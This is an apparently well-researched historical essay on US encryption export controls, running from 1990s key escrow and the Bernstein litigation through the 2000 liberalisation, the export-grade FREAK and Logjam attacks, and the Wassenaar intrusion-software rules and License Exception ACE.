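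The administration then moved escrow into the export rules, where it had more leverage. In August 1995 it proposed to let software with keys of up to 64 bits move to the Commerce list if the keys were "properly escrowed." Escrowed products were the ones the administration most wanted people to buy, but in a rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 13, the Bureau of Export Administration put special controls on those that moved to the Commerce list. It excluded them from the easy terms for mass-market software and controlled the programs even when anyone could download them.

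### The move to the Commerce Department, 1996

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of all encryption to the Commerce list, except products made for military use. Software companies had long wanted this because Commerce had looser rules on customers and foreign availability. But his memorandum, the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), removed much of the benefit. It kept controls on exports to all destinations and required officials to return encryption to the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law that left Commerce with too little power over it.

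The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the main rule of December 30, quotes the president's finding in the accompanying executive order that encryption exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sellers. The order therefore stopped the foreign availability rules from applying to encryption. It also stated that courts could not review questions of foreign availability without exposing classified information. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996), published the same day, states that the transfer "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items." The State Department's encryption licensing personnel moved to Commerce with the files.

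Clinton's memorandum also made it an export to put encryption software on an internet site that foreigners could reach, unless the owner took adequate precautions. The rules covered source code, the text that programmers write, because a computer can easily turn it into a working program. They did not cover the same code printed in a book, though the bureau reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

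The main concession was on key length. For two years from January 1997, a company could export 56-bit products without a license to all but seven countries, after a review, if it promised to help build a system of "key recovery." This was largely escrow, renamed because the old term had become unpopular. Key recovery products would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's help or knowledge. The company had to submit a plan with milestones, and the bureau decided every six months whether to renew its permission. The bureau estimated that writing a plan took 40 hours and each progress report took eight.

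The government offered the bargain because the 40-bit limit had become hard to defend after researchers publicly broke messages encrypted at that length, but it still wanted to prevent the export of strong encryption it couldn't read. Companies could export 56-bit products at once in return for providing access later. The plan depended on customers wanting products that gave the American government access to their messages, and the response to Clipper had already suggested that few did.

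Key recovery also suited the police better than the NSA. A detective with a court order can ask for a key to one suspect's messages, but an intelligence agency wants to read the messages of foreign governments, often friendly ones, without asking anyone. Diffie and Landau think the intelligence agencies became less vocal in supporting the administration's proposals as those proposals moved toward police needs.

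### Exceptions by customer, 1998

Forty-five commenters replied to the 1996 rule, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), issued on September 22, describes their complaints. Some said licensing had become harder. The State Department had let exporters add a country to a license by letter, while Commerce required a new application. Commerce also brought in agencies that had not previously reviewed encryption, and for some destinations it required certificates of end use that State had not. The bureau addressed some of the complaints by allowing the letters and confirming that antivirus software needed no license. It also specified that a key-recovery product must identify the holder of its key at least every three hours, where the old text had said "reasonable frequency."

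The same rule let banks in listed countries receive encryption of any key length without a license, and their suppliers did not have to promise key recovery. On December 31, the day the two-year bargain was due to end, the bureau also stopped requiring key-recovery plans for 56-bit products, in a rule published in the Federal Register (1998). It let foreign subsidiaries of American companies receive encryption of any key length in all but the seven excluded countries. Insurers, health organizations and online merchants in listed countries could also receive it, but foreign military hospitals and drug manufacturers could not.

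By then computers had become faster, but not nearly 65,000 times faster than in 1992. If their speed doubled every eighteen months, about four of the 16 added bits offset the gain, and the other twelve loosened the limit. Yet the rules were longer than ever. Whether an American company could export 128-bit software without a license now depended on who the buyer was, where it was and what it would do with the program, and the bureau had to define "financial institution," "health and medical end-user" and "on-line merchant." The written rules were growing and weakening at the same time, as the computer limits had, but now one small bureau made both kinds of change, often in the same paragraph.

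The exceptions followed a pattern. A merchant could use strong encryption to take orders and payments, but not for general messaging or messages between customers. A bank could encrypt its dealings with its customers, but the customers could not use the system to write to each other. The bureau relaxed the rules where businesses complained most and kept them for ordinary conversation, where widespread encryption would do the most damage to bulk interception. That was a decent reason to patch the rules instead of rewriting them, as long as people kept holding their conversations outside the exempted systems.

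These rules did not cover foreign suppliers, so the Clinton administration turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 1998 its members agreed not to control mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. Diffie and Landau call this a coup for the administration, because it implied that members would control anything stronger. But members could still decide on their own exports, and some, such as Denmark, had never restricted encryption.

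### Weaker encryption at home

No American law limited the encryption that Americans could use, but Diffie and Landau explain how the export rules limited it in practice. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. It could have sold a stronger version at home, but the two versions would have had to work together, and foreign customers would have known that theirs was second best. Few Americans bought software for its security, so the stronger version would not have been worth the trouble. Security also has to be part of a product's design from the start, which makes it hard to add later for one market.

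The Research Council's committee reached the same conclusion from company evidence. It found that writing a second version with a longer key cost fairly little, and that most of the expense came from marketing and supporting two products. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser. The version sold in shops used keys of up to 128 bits, and the version on the internet, which foreigners could download, used 40-bit keys. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version because that was easier. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American users could replace with a stronger one if they knew and cared enough.

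Some companies dropped features that the rules allowed. The State Department and the NSA treated a program as a munition if users could plug their own encryption into it, even if the program contained no encryption itself, so one large vendor avoided building its software in separate modules. Another company removed all the encryption from a product, even though it could have freely exported the part that verified users' identities.

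Diffie and Landau believe the government came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. The Research Council documents the domestic effect without saying that officials intended it. Officials certainly knew about it, because the FBI told the committee in December 1995 that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products inside the United States.

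## Why the encryption limits were lifted in 2000, and what remains

At the start of 1999, an American company still needed a license to sell a program with 128-bit keys to most kinds of foreign customers. On September 16, Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would stop being the main test, and the new rule took effect on January 14, 2000. By then five pressures had been building for years. People were copying encryption abroad, faster computers were breaking weak keys, foreign companies were selling strong products, judges were questioning the rules, and software companies were winning over Congress. The evidence suggests these pressures differed a good deal in strength.

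### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann (2001) recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that in June 1991 one friend posted it to Peacenet, a service that political activists all over the world could reach. Another posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, with the label "US only." PGP left the country anyway, and by September 1992 volunteers had helped produce a second version in ten foreign languages.

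Federal prosecutors in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. In *Strong Cryptography*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank opposed to the controls, Reinhold (1999) supposed that the prosecutors could not work out who had exported the program. Diffie and Landau point instead to MIT Press, which had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government never challenged the book, and it would have been awkward to prosecute a programmer over text that a university press was selling in shops. Zimmermann (2021) says the case also made PGP more popular.

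People exported PGP's source code as a printed book. In September 1995, *new source of PGP sourcecode* by Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described rebuilding the program by scanning the book. The book's foreword warned that it might not be exportable, but international distributors did not seem to care. Two years later, activists bought a newer version in 12 volumes and took the 6,000 pages to Norway to scan, as The Irish Times reported in *Publish and be scanned*. This was legal because the rules did not cover printed code, and although the scanning was tedious, only one group had to do it.

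Users abroad could also easily strengthen the encryption in ordinary software. According to Denning's *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (1997), foreign users of the 40-bit Netscape and Microsoft browsers could install a foreign add-on called SafePassage, which encrypted their web traffic with 128-bit keys.

Still, PGP had been circulating for more than eight years when the controls ended, so evasion alone can't explain the timing. A user had to find PGP, install it and persuade correspondents to do the same. Denning reports that the FBI's computer analysis team encountered encryption in 2 percent of 350 cases in 1994 and in 5 to 6 percent of 500 cases in 1996, a fourfold rise but only to 25 or 30 cases.

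### Breaking keys in public

A series of public contests discredited the 40-bit limit. In January 1997, RSA Data Security, the company that owned the two encryption methods approved for export in 1992, offered prizes for finding the keys to test messages, from $1,000 for 40 bits to $10,000 for 56 bits. Denning describes the early searches. A July 1998 announcement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, and EFF's *Cracking DES* describe the later ones.

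| Key length | Date | Who found the key | Computers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1995 | Damien Doligez, a French student | 120 workstations and a few supercomputers | 8 days |
| 40 bits | January 1997 | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student | 250 networked computers | 3.5 hours |
| 48 bits | Early 1997 | Germano Caronni, a Swiss student | More than 3,500 computers on the internet | 13 days |
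| 56 bits | Early 1998 | Internet volunteers | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| 56 bits | July 1998 | EFF | One personal computer with custom chips | 56 hours |
| 56 bits | January 1999 | EFF and Distributed.Net, a volunteer network | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

EFF opposed the controls and built its machine to discredit DES, the 56-bit government standard. The machine cost less than $250,000 and tested 88 billion keys a second. In July 1998 it found the key in 56 hours, which was somewhat lucky because it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. Trying all of them would have taken nine and a half days. At that speed, a machine could try every 40-bit key in under 13 seconds.

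Specialists had expected this. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener had designed a $1 million machine that would, on paper, break DES in three and a half hours. But the NSA had estimated that a $30 million Cray supercomputer would need more than a year. EFF's machine cost less than a hundredth as much and was at least forty times faster, because its chips did nothing except test DES keys. The NSA had based its estimate on a general-purpose computer, which is poorly suited to that task.

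Two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration agreed to let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. By then buyers no longer wanted 56-bit products. Diffie and Landau write that users around the world had come to expect 128-bit keys, and that very strong encryption seemed to cost no more than weak encryption. Denning thought such keys were far longer than most people needed and attributed the demand mainly to public perception. Whatever the reason for the demand, raising the limit from 56 to 64 bits would not have satisfied it.

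### Counting foreign products

On June 10, 1999, researchers from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates published *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey of encryption products made outside the United States. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, trace the project to the debate over export controls. Hoffman and colleagues found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than an earlier version of the survey listed in December 1997. Britain made 139 of them and Germany 104. At least 167 products used methods stronger than DES.

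The researchers posted a call for information on technical mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. These were reasonable ways to find out what products existed, but they didn't measure sales, so a free program with a dozen users counted as much as a bank's security system. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, provided part of the money. Over the years, the researchers bought or downloaded many foreign products and judged them about as good on average as American ones. The National Research Council's committee was less favorable in 1996, when it found serious mistakes in some foreign products.

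The clearest sign of lost business was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. German banks could get only weak encryption in American browsers, and Brokat sold them something stronger. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that Brokat held half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies had lost a banking software market worth much more than the encryption itself.

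Another competitor, Baltimore Technologies, sold a program that upgraded 40-bit browsers to 128-bit encryption. The Finnish company Data Fellows had NASA and the US Air Force as customers, although American companies could legally have sold them encryption of any strength.

According to the university's own page on CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the survey arguably led to changes in the controls. The researchers presented it to Congress three months before Gore's announcement. But the administration had dismissed the survey's predecessors, which had found hundreds of foreign products since 1993.

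### Bernstein and Junger

Two professors argued in court that the encryption rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The first, Daniel Bernstein, sued in February 1995 while still a doctoral student at Berkeley. American rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any text into a short code that nobody can reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and had written a program called Snuffle, less than four printed pages long, that makes an encryption system out of a hash function. The State Department had told him that publishing it required a license.

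On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, as economists use graphs. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. American courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, and the encryption rules had almost none. Officials could refuse a license for anything that seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and courts could not review a refusal. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the case to the President.

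The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer do something. The majority answered that code's practical use does not remove its protection as speech. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to run it and have no interest in its ideas. On that view, Bernstein could defend his right to publish Snuffle but could not have the whole rule struck down.

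The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form in which companies sell most programs. A similar Supreme Court ruling would therefore have freed researchers and open-source programmers but might have done little for companies like Microsoft.

The ruling never came into force. The government asked for a rehearing by eleven judges, and the court withdrew the opinion. After the January 2000 rule came out, the judges returned the case to the lower court without rehearing it. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003), a government lawyer told the lower court in October 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules. The judge dismissed the case the next year without deciding whether those rules were constitutional.

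Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said an electronic copy might need a license. In *Junger v. Daley*, decided on April 4, 2000, the Sixth Circuit became the second appeals court to hold that the First Amendment protects source code. It left open whether national security could still justify the restrictions and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new rule.

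That decision came too late to influence the January rule, and the one in Bernstein's case probably influenced only part of it. Diffie and Landau think the government was relieved to avoid a Supreme Court ruling. The rule's generous terms for open-source code are consistent with their view, since those terms cover the kind of publishing Bernstein wanted to do.

### Sales forecasts and bills in Congress

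The most quoted figure in the debate came from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank. In 1998 it forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between $37 billion and $96 billion over five years, according to Reinhold. Even the lower figure is more than $7 billion a year. EFF cited a 1993 estimate that DES products brought in more than $125 million a year, and Denning put encryption at only 1 to 3 percent of the software market. So almost all of the forecast loss would have had to come from other products that customers rejected because the encryption was weak. This happened with Brokat, but one company is weak evidence for such a large sum. Nobody could check the forecast later, because the controls mostly ended less than two years into the period.

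The advisory committee that described Brokat called the controls a serious but not the only factor in a company's success. It said that many business customers had encryption on a checklist and would not buy a product without it. It also found that key recovery had hurt American products in general, because European competitors told customers that every American product had a back door.

In 1996, members of Congress began introducing bills to loosen the controls. President Clinton promised a veto, and the supporters never had enough votes to override one. But their numbers grew, and in 1999 the main bill, Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE), passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. A Senate committee approved a bill of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. SAFE was on its way to the House floor when the White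 House announced that it would make similar changes itself, and neither bill went any further.

By relaxing the rule before Congress passed a law, the administration kept its discretion over encryption exports, because the Commerce Department could rewrite its own rule at any time. Gore was also running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, where the old policy was hated.

### What the January 2000 rule changed

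The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed key length as the dividing line and sorted exports mostly by product and customer:

- Companies could sell encryption of any strength to any foreign individual or business. They had to submit the product for review first, and could ship after 30 days if the bureau raised no objection.
- They could sell "retail" products to anyone, including foreign governments. To count as retail, a product had to be widely available, and the bureau also considered how companies sold it, whether buyers could modify it and how much support it needed.
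- Other sales to foreign governments still needed a license.
- Programmers could post open-source code online if they emailed the bureau its location or a copy.
- Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits left the encryption controls after a review, as Wassenaar members had agreed.

Encryption exports to seven countries under terrorism sanctions, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned. The special terms for banks, insurers, hospitals and online merchants ended because every business now had better ones.

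The retail category looks like the product of a bargain. American intelligence mainly listens to national communication networks, so the rule freed desktop software for export and kept some control over network equipment. Diffie and Landau's examples are Windows NT, which became free to export, and custom-designed telephone switches, which did not. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, they point out that the NSA approved the change knowing that it would make some traffic unreadable.

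This greatly weakened the legal limits but did not make the rules simple. The amendments filled about a dozen pages and modified several hundred pages of rules.

### Which pressure was decisive

Congress had the most influence on when the controls ended. The other pressures had existed for years without forcing a general relaxation, and the administration changed course just as a bill was about to reach the House floor. Software companies had the strongest motive to push for the bill, and the growth of internet commerce gave them allies among banks and shops. Diffie and Landau also list the internet first among the causes, because it created strong demand for encryption.

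The other pressures made the old policy harder to defend. EFF's machine made it embarrassing to call DES secure. With open-source software, officials had no single manufacturer to hold responsible, since foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system that had been exported without it. The Defense Department also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, and companies would not build strong security into it unless they could sell the same product abroad.

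The United States loosened its encryption controls faster in response to one change in European rules than it had in response to years of lists of foreign encryption products. It had persuaded Wassenaar's members to adopt a 64-bit limit in December 1998, reportedly by threatening Sweden with trade sanctions. Then a report for the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting satellite and other commercial traffic, and many Europeans concluded that it was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union ended its controls on encryption trade among its members and with close partners, and on July 17 Washington announced matching terms. In October the Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped the waiting period and the separate treatment of governments for the EU and eight other countries.

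### Whether the controls failed

Reinhold called the controls futile because anyone with an internet connection could download strong encryption. In the same paper, Reinhold blamed them for delaying electronic commerce and leaving American computers insecure. These claims can both be true, because the controls could fail to stop people determined to get strong encryption and still harm people who used whatever came with their software.

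Measured against the second group, the controls delayed strong encryption. The limit that kept mass-market programs to weak encryption began with the 1992 agreement and was loosened in stages until 2000, so the delay was at most about eight years and probably shorter. In December 1996 only a tenth of some 650,000 public websites offered encrypted connections, according to Denning, even though the rules allowed 40-bit encryption everywhere and any strength inside the United States. Export law can't explain why the other nine-tenths offered none. Diffie and Landau themselves point out that encryption is expensive to build in and does little good until almost everyone has it.

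They nevertheless judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. That is generous, because hardly any civilians wanted encryption for most of those years, and the policy was not seriously tested until the 1990s.

The relaxed rules stayed in place after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few weeks later, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

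### The rules that remain

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) listed the remaining controls as a review before sale, reports after export, and licenses for sales to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern. Later amendments mostly reduced these requirements. In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted as obsolete the license exception for key-recovery products, which companies had had no reason to use since 2000. In 2010 the bureau's rule *Encryption Export Controls* let companies export products of lesser security concern without waiting for a review. A 2021 rule ended the email notice requirement for open-source code, except for code that uses nonstandard encryption methods.

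The license exception for encryption, ENC, is still in the regulations. A company can now classify most ordinary products itself, and for many of them it must send BIS only a yearly list. It must submit more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, to BIS and wait 30 days. It must also report many of those sales twice a year, and some sales to governments outside a list of friendly countries still need a license. For most software companies this is routine paperwork, which helps explain why nobody has fought hard to abolish the remaining rules.

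### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Weak encryption stayed in use long after the law that had required it was lifted. In the 1990s, American and export versions of the same program had to work together, so each listed the encryption methods it supported and the two used the strongest they shared. The standard for secure web connections therefore included "export-grade" options, with 40-bit keys for the messages and 512-bit public keys for exchanging them. Public keys have to be much longer because there are better ways to attack them than trying every key. After 2000 nobody needed the export-grade options, but removing them earned no one any money and might have locked out some old software, so many servers kept them.

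In March 2015 researchers, mostly at the French institute Inria and Microsoft Research, announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and because of a bug, several major browsers accepted it although they had not requested it. The attacker could break the key in about seven hours on rented cloud computers, for roughly $100. Many servers reused the same weak key for long periods, so breaking one key exposed many connections. Scans by the University of Michigan found that about 37 percent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered export-grade keys.

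Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It used a flaw in the web security standard, so even browsers without the FREAK bug were exposed. Servers using the key exchange that Logjam attacks share large prime numbers, and most of the computation in an attack depends only on the prime. After about a week of computing for one 512-bit prime, the researchers could break individual connections in around a minute. About 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. FREAK had also affected government sites, including the NSA's public website.

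## Controls on intrusion software, 2011 to 2026

After uprisings brought down several Arab governments in 2011, their archives showed which Western companies had sold them surveillance technology. The French company Amesys had supplied Libya with Eagle, a system that inspected traffic on the country's internet backbone. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Gaddafi government used it against dissidents, journalists and human rights campaigners. A July 2015 comment to the Commerce Department by the British charity Privacy International also describes interrogators who read activists' private text messages out to them during torture. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015), by the computer scientist Collin Anderson and five advocacy groups, lists other reports from 2011 that a British company offered spyware to Egypt and an Italian company worked on a surveillance project in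 Syria.

Export law covered little of the spyware trade, and part of it only by accident. In 2012 the British government decided that Gamma, the company behind the FinFisher spyware, needed licenses to sell it outside the European Union because it contained encryption. Privacy International and EFF, one of the five groups that wrote with Anderson, had campaigned against encryption controls in the 1990s. Both now wanted governments to adopt narrow controls on spyware itself.

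In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance technology to their common list. France proposed the entry on internet monitoring systems after the Amesys reports, and Britain proposed the one on intrusion software. Human rights are not among Wassenaar's formal reasons for listing an item, but Privacy International thinks they were part of both governments' motives. Export Law Blog (2013) found both entries somewhat narrower than it had expected from early reports.

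### What the 2013 entries cover

The French entry applies only to a system that analyzes traffic on a "carrier class" network at the level of individual applications, extracts and indexes the content, searches it by personal characteristics such as a name, and maps the target's relationships. Privacy International thought this would catch Eagle but miss many rival products, since a monitoring system that lacked one function would not be covered. Few people objected to the entry, and when BIS finally adopted it in a final rule of May 2022, the bureau predicted that it would not control many products.

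The British entry caused nearly all the trouble. Wassenaar defines intrusion software by two conditions. First, somebody must have specially designed or modified the software to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures." These include address randomization, which moves the parts of a program around in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are, and sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach. Second, the software must do at least one of two things:

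- extract data from a device, or modify the data on it;
- change the standard execution path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices.

The list controls the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical know-how for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. For police spyware, exporters need a license for the program on the government's server that creates the spyware, installs it and sends it commands, but not for the spyware on the target's phone. British officials told Privacy International that they chose this structure to protect security researchers, who send each other samples of malicious software, and people with infected phones, who carry the spyware across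 borders without knowing it.

The control on know-how removed much of that protection, because a researcher could send a sample abroad, but explaining how to build one was a controlled export.

### Why the definition caught ordinary tools

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argues that the definition of intrusion software describes basic programming techniques. Its best example is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a running program's functions and redirects them to new code. Programmers use it to debug software and to fix flaws without waiting for the manufacturer, and malware writers use it too. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, also installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path.

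They also objected to controlling tools that "generate" intrusion software. Software companies have more bugs than they can fix, so they want to know which ones an attacker could use. The most convincing proof is a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the bug, and researchers were building programs to produce exploits automatically. Such a program generates intrusion software by design, although its purpose is to help companies fix the worst bugs first.

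Some of the paper's other examples are weaker, including fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program malformed input until it crashes. British licensing officials told Privacy International that the entries were not meant to cover fuzzers, and a fuzzer that only finds crashes isn't specially designed to produce exploits. Bratus and colleagues answered that modern fuzzers increasingly build the exploit too, because a list of crashes alone is of little use.

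Their alternative was to control "exfiltration software," which sends out data it did not create without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Spyware has to send out the data it collects, so this definition would cover it while leaving most exploits uncontrolled. But permission depends on how someone uses a program, and a vendor could claim that it had designed the product for administrators to run on their own networks. Bratus accepted the general point in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (December 2015), where he argued that export controls tend to define technology by capability to avoid judging intent, and that this doesn't work for software.

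### The American proposal of May 2015

The European Union put the entries into its law at the start of 2015. BIS could have issued a binding rule at once but instead published a proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and admitted that it did not know what the impact would be.

The proposal was stricter than Wassenaar required. It called for a license for every destination except Canada and allowed almost no exceptions. Under a general Wassenaar note, members do not control software that anyone can buy in ordinary shops. British officials were relying on that note to release most commercial tools for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network. BIS removed these items from its mass-market exception, as it had long done with strong encryption. Many testing tools already needed a review because they contained encryption,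 but companies could then ship them under the encryption exception, ENC, an option the proposal also withdrew.

BIS promised favorable review for American subsidiaries in most countries, for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and for "foreign commercial partners" in friendly countries. By default, it would refuse tools that contained or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Applicants would have to hand over source code if asked.

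### A bug report to a foreign company

In a public comment, Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, reviewed the bureau's published answers to questions about the proposal. Readers can work out from those answers what would have happened to an ordinary report of a security flaw.

Suppose a researcher in New Hampshire finds a flaw in software that a German company sells for controlling water pumps, and the company does not know about it. The report has three parts:

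1. **A description of the flaw and its causes.** BIS said that this information was free, so the researcher can send it.
2. **An exploit that proves the flaw is dangerous.** The researcher writes code that gets past address randomization and makes the pump software open the Windows calculator, a customary harmless demonstration. The code defeats a countermeasure and changes the execution path, so it is intrusion software. The researcher can still send it, because the entries don't control intrusion software itself.
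3. **An explanation of how the exploit reliably gets past the protection, and how to build others like it.** This is technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher needs a license to send it to Germany.

BIS said that the export rules do not apply if the company and the researcher understand that the information will become public. But owners of industrial equipment may be unable to install a fix for years, so they have good reason to keep such reports secret. Bratus noted that many never become public. The researcher could apply for a license, but the favorable policy for commercial partners required a contract with an American company, which an independent researcher would usually lack.

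Without the third part, the German company would have a working attack but would have to figure out for itself why it worked. According to Bratus, companies in this position often block the one exploit they received and leave the underlying flaw in place. The rule would also have applied inside the United States, where showing the explanation to a foreign engineer on a work visa would have been a deemed export.

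Bratus feared that the presumption of denial would apply to such explanations, because any newly discovered flaw is a zero-day. Bratus probably overstated the risk, because BIS had answered that the presumption concerned tools for delivering zero-day exploits, though it never defined the term.

### Almost 300 comments

The Federal Register's website lists 264 comments on the proposal, and BIS later counted almost 300. According to the bureau's summary, commenters mainly complained that the entries covered more than intended, that the license requirements burdened legitimate security work, and that the control on know-how could cripple research.

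Google made the most concrete objection. Martin and Willis (2015), a company lawyer and a member of its Chrome security team, wrote that Google would need thousands of licenses, "maybe even tens of thousands." It had security staff in many countries, and the proposal had no exception for transfers within a company, so an email, a bug-tracker entry or a conversation in a corridor could be an export. By then Google had also paid more than $4 million to outside researchers in more than 30 countries for reporting flaws. Google was an interested party, but its estimate is plausible given how the proposal worked. The company asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a bug to get it fixed, and for a change to the Wassenaar text.

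Microsoft argued that licensing would slow the response to attacks. Trade associations including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objected, according to Defense Daily. The critics gained an example in September 2015, when Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of getting licenses in time under Japan's version of the control, as eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* reported. Contestants demonstrate new exploits and give the details to the manufacturers, so the withdrawal reduced the number of flaws reported.

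### The human rights case

Human rights groups also criticized the proposal, but they wanted BIS to fix it and keep the control. In *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes*, published in May 2014, some had applauded the Wassenaar entries. Privacy International had warned about overreach earlier, in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*.

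Supporters of the controls got their strongest evidence in July 2015, while the comment period was open, when someone published the internal documents of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan. Privacy International found customers in some 45 countries, among them Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Uzbekistan. The documents also showed that the company had faced no export restrictions before the Wassenaar entries took effect, and that it believed it now needed a separate license for each sale outside Wassenaar's membership. The charity also pointed out that licensing creates records that can expose a sale even when officials approve it.

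Anderson and the five groups proposed instead that BIS exempt mass-market software, issue broad licenses for selling testing tools to private customers, and control know-how only when it went to governments or was meant for military or police use. This would have lifted controls on nearly everything Google was worried about and on the pump company's bug report. It would have kept controls on businesses like Hacking Team, because only governments bought its product.

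The groups did not expect too much from the control because manufacturers outside Wassenaar countries could still sell. However, the groups believed that products from member countries were often more sophisticated.

### Back to Wassenaar, 2016 and 2017

BIS chose to seek changes to the text that every member was supposed to apply, rather than add American exceptions to a defective text. The government returned to Wassenaar for negotiations in 2016 and 2017. The American delegation included outside security experts, among them Katie Moussouris, who in 2026 compared the episode with controls on AI models in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

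The members published three significant changes in December 2017:

- The entries for equipment and software now cover "command and control" of intrusion software, where they used to cover operating it or communicating with it. A sandbox that runs captured malicious software in order to study it communicates with that software but doesn't command it.
- The entry on know-how excludes information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
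- The software entry excludes products that only provide basic updates and upgrades.

Grooten (2017) reported the result for the security industry in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. Under the new text, the researcher in New Hampshire can send all three parts of the report because the pump company is responsible for fixing its own software. Wassenaar defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them.

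The exclusion does not cover some research. Two specialists who compare attack techniques with no particular flaw to repair, for example, are not disclosing a vulnerability as the exclusion defines it. The negotiators listed good purposes for which people may share the know-how but left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, so the objections to that definition still apply. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) reviewed the debate and still found many problems in defining cyber weapons rigorously.

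### License Exception ACE

American companies waited almost four more years for a rule. In October 2021 BIS published *Information Security Controls* (2021), an interim final rule due to take effect in January 2022, but then postponed it to March 7, more than eight years after the Wassenaar agreement. The Commerce Department said the rule would help ensure that American companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices," according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021).

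The rule added the Wassenaar entries to the Commerce list and then released most exports through a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). An exporter has to ask several questions in turn:

1. **Is the item covered?** Published software and technology, including open-source code, are outside the rules. Items with certain encryption functions stay under the encryption entries.
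2. **Where is it going?** ACE does not cover countries under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea.
3. **Is the customer a government?** ACE does not cover government customers from any country in BIS's group D, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. There are small exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, mainly for investigating and responding to attacks.
4. **Is it a private customer in a country of particular concern, such as China?** Then ACE generally does not apply, except for disclosing flaws, responding to incidents, or selling intrusion tools to American subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civilian hospitals.
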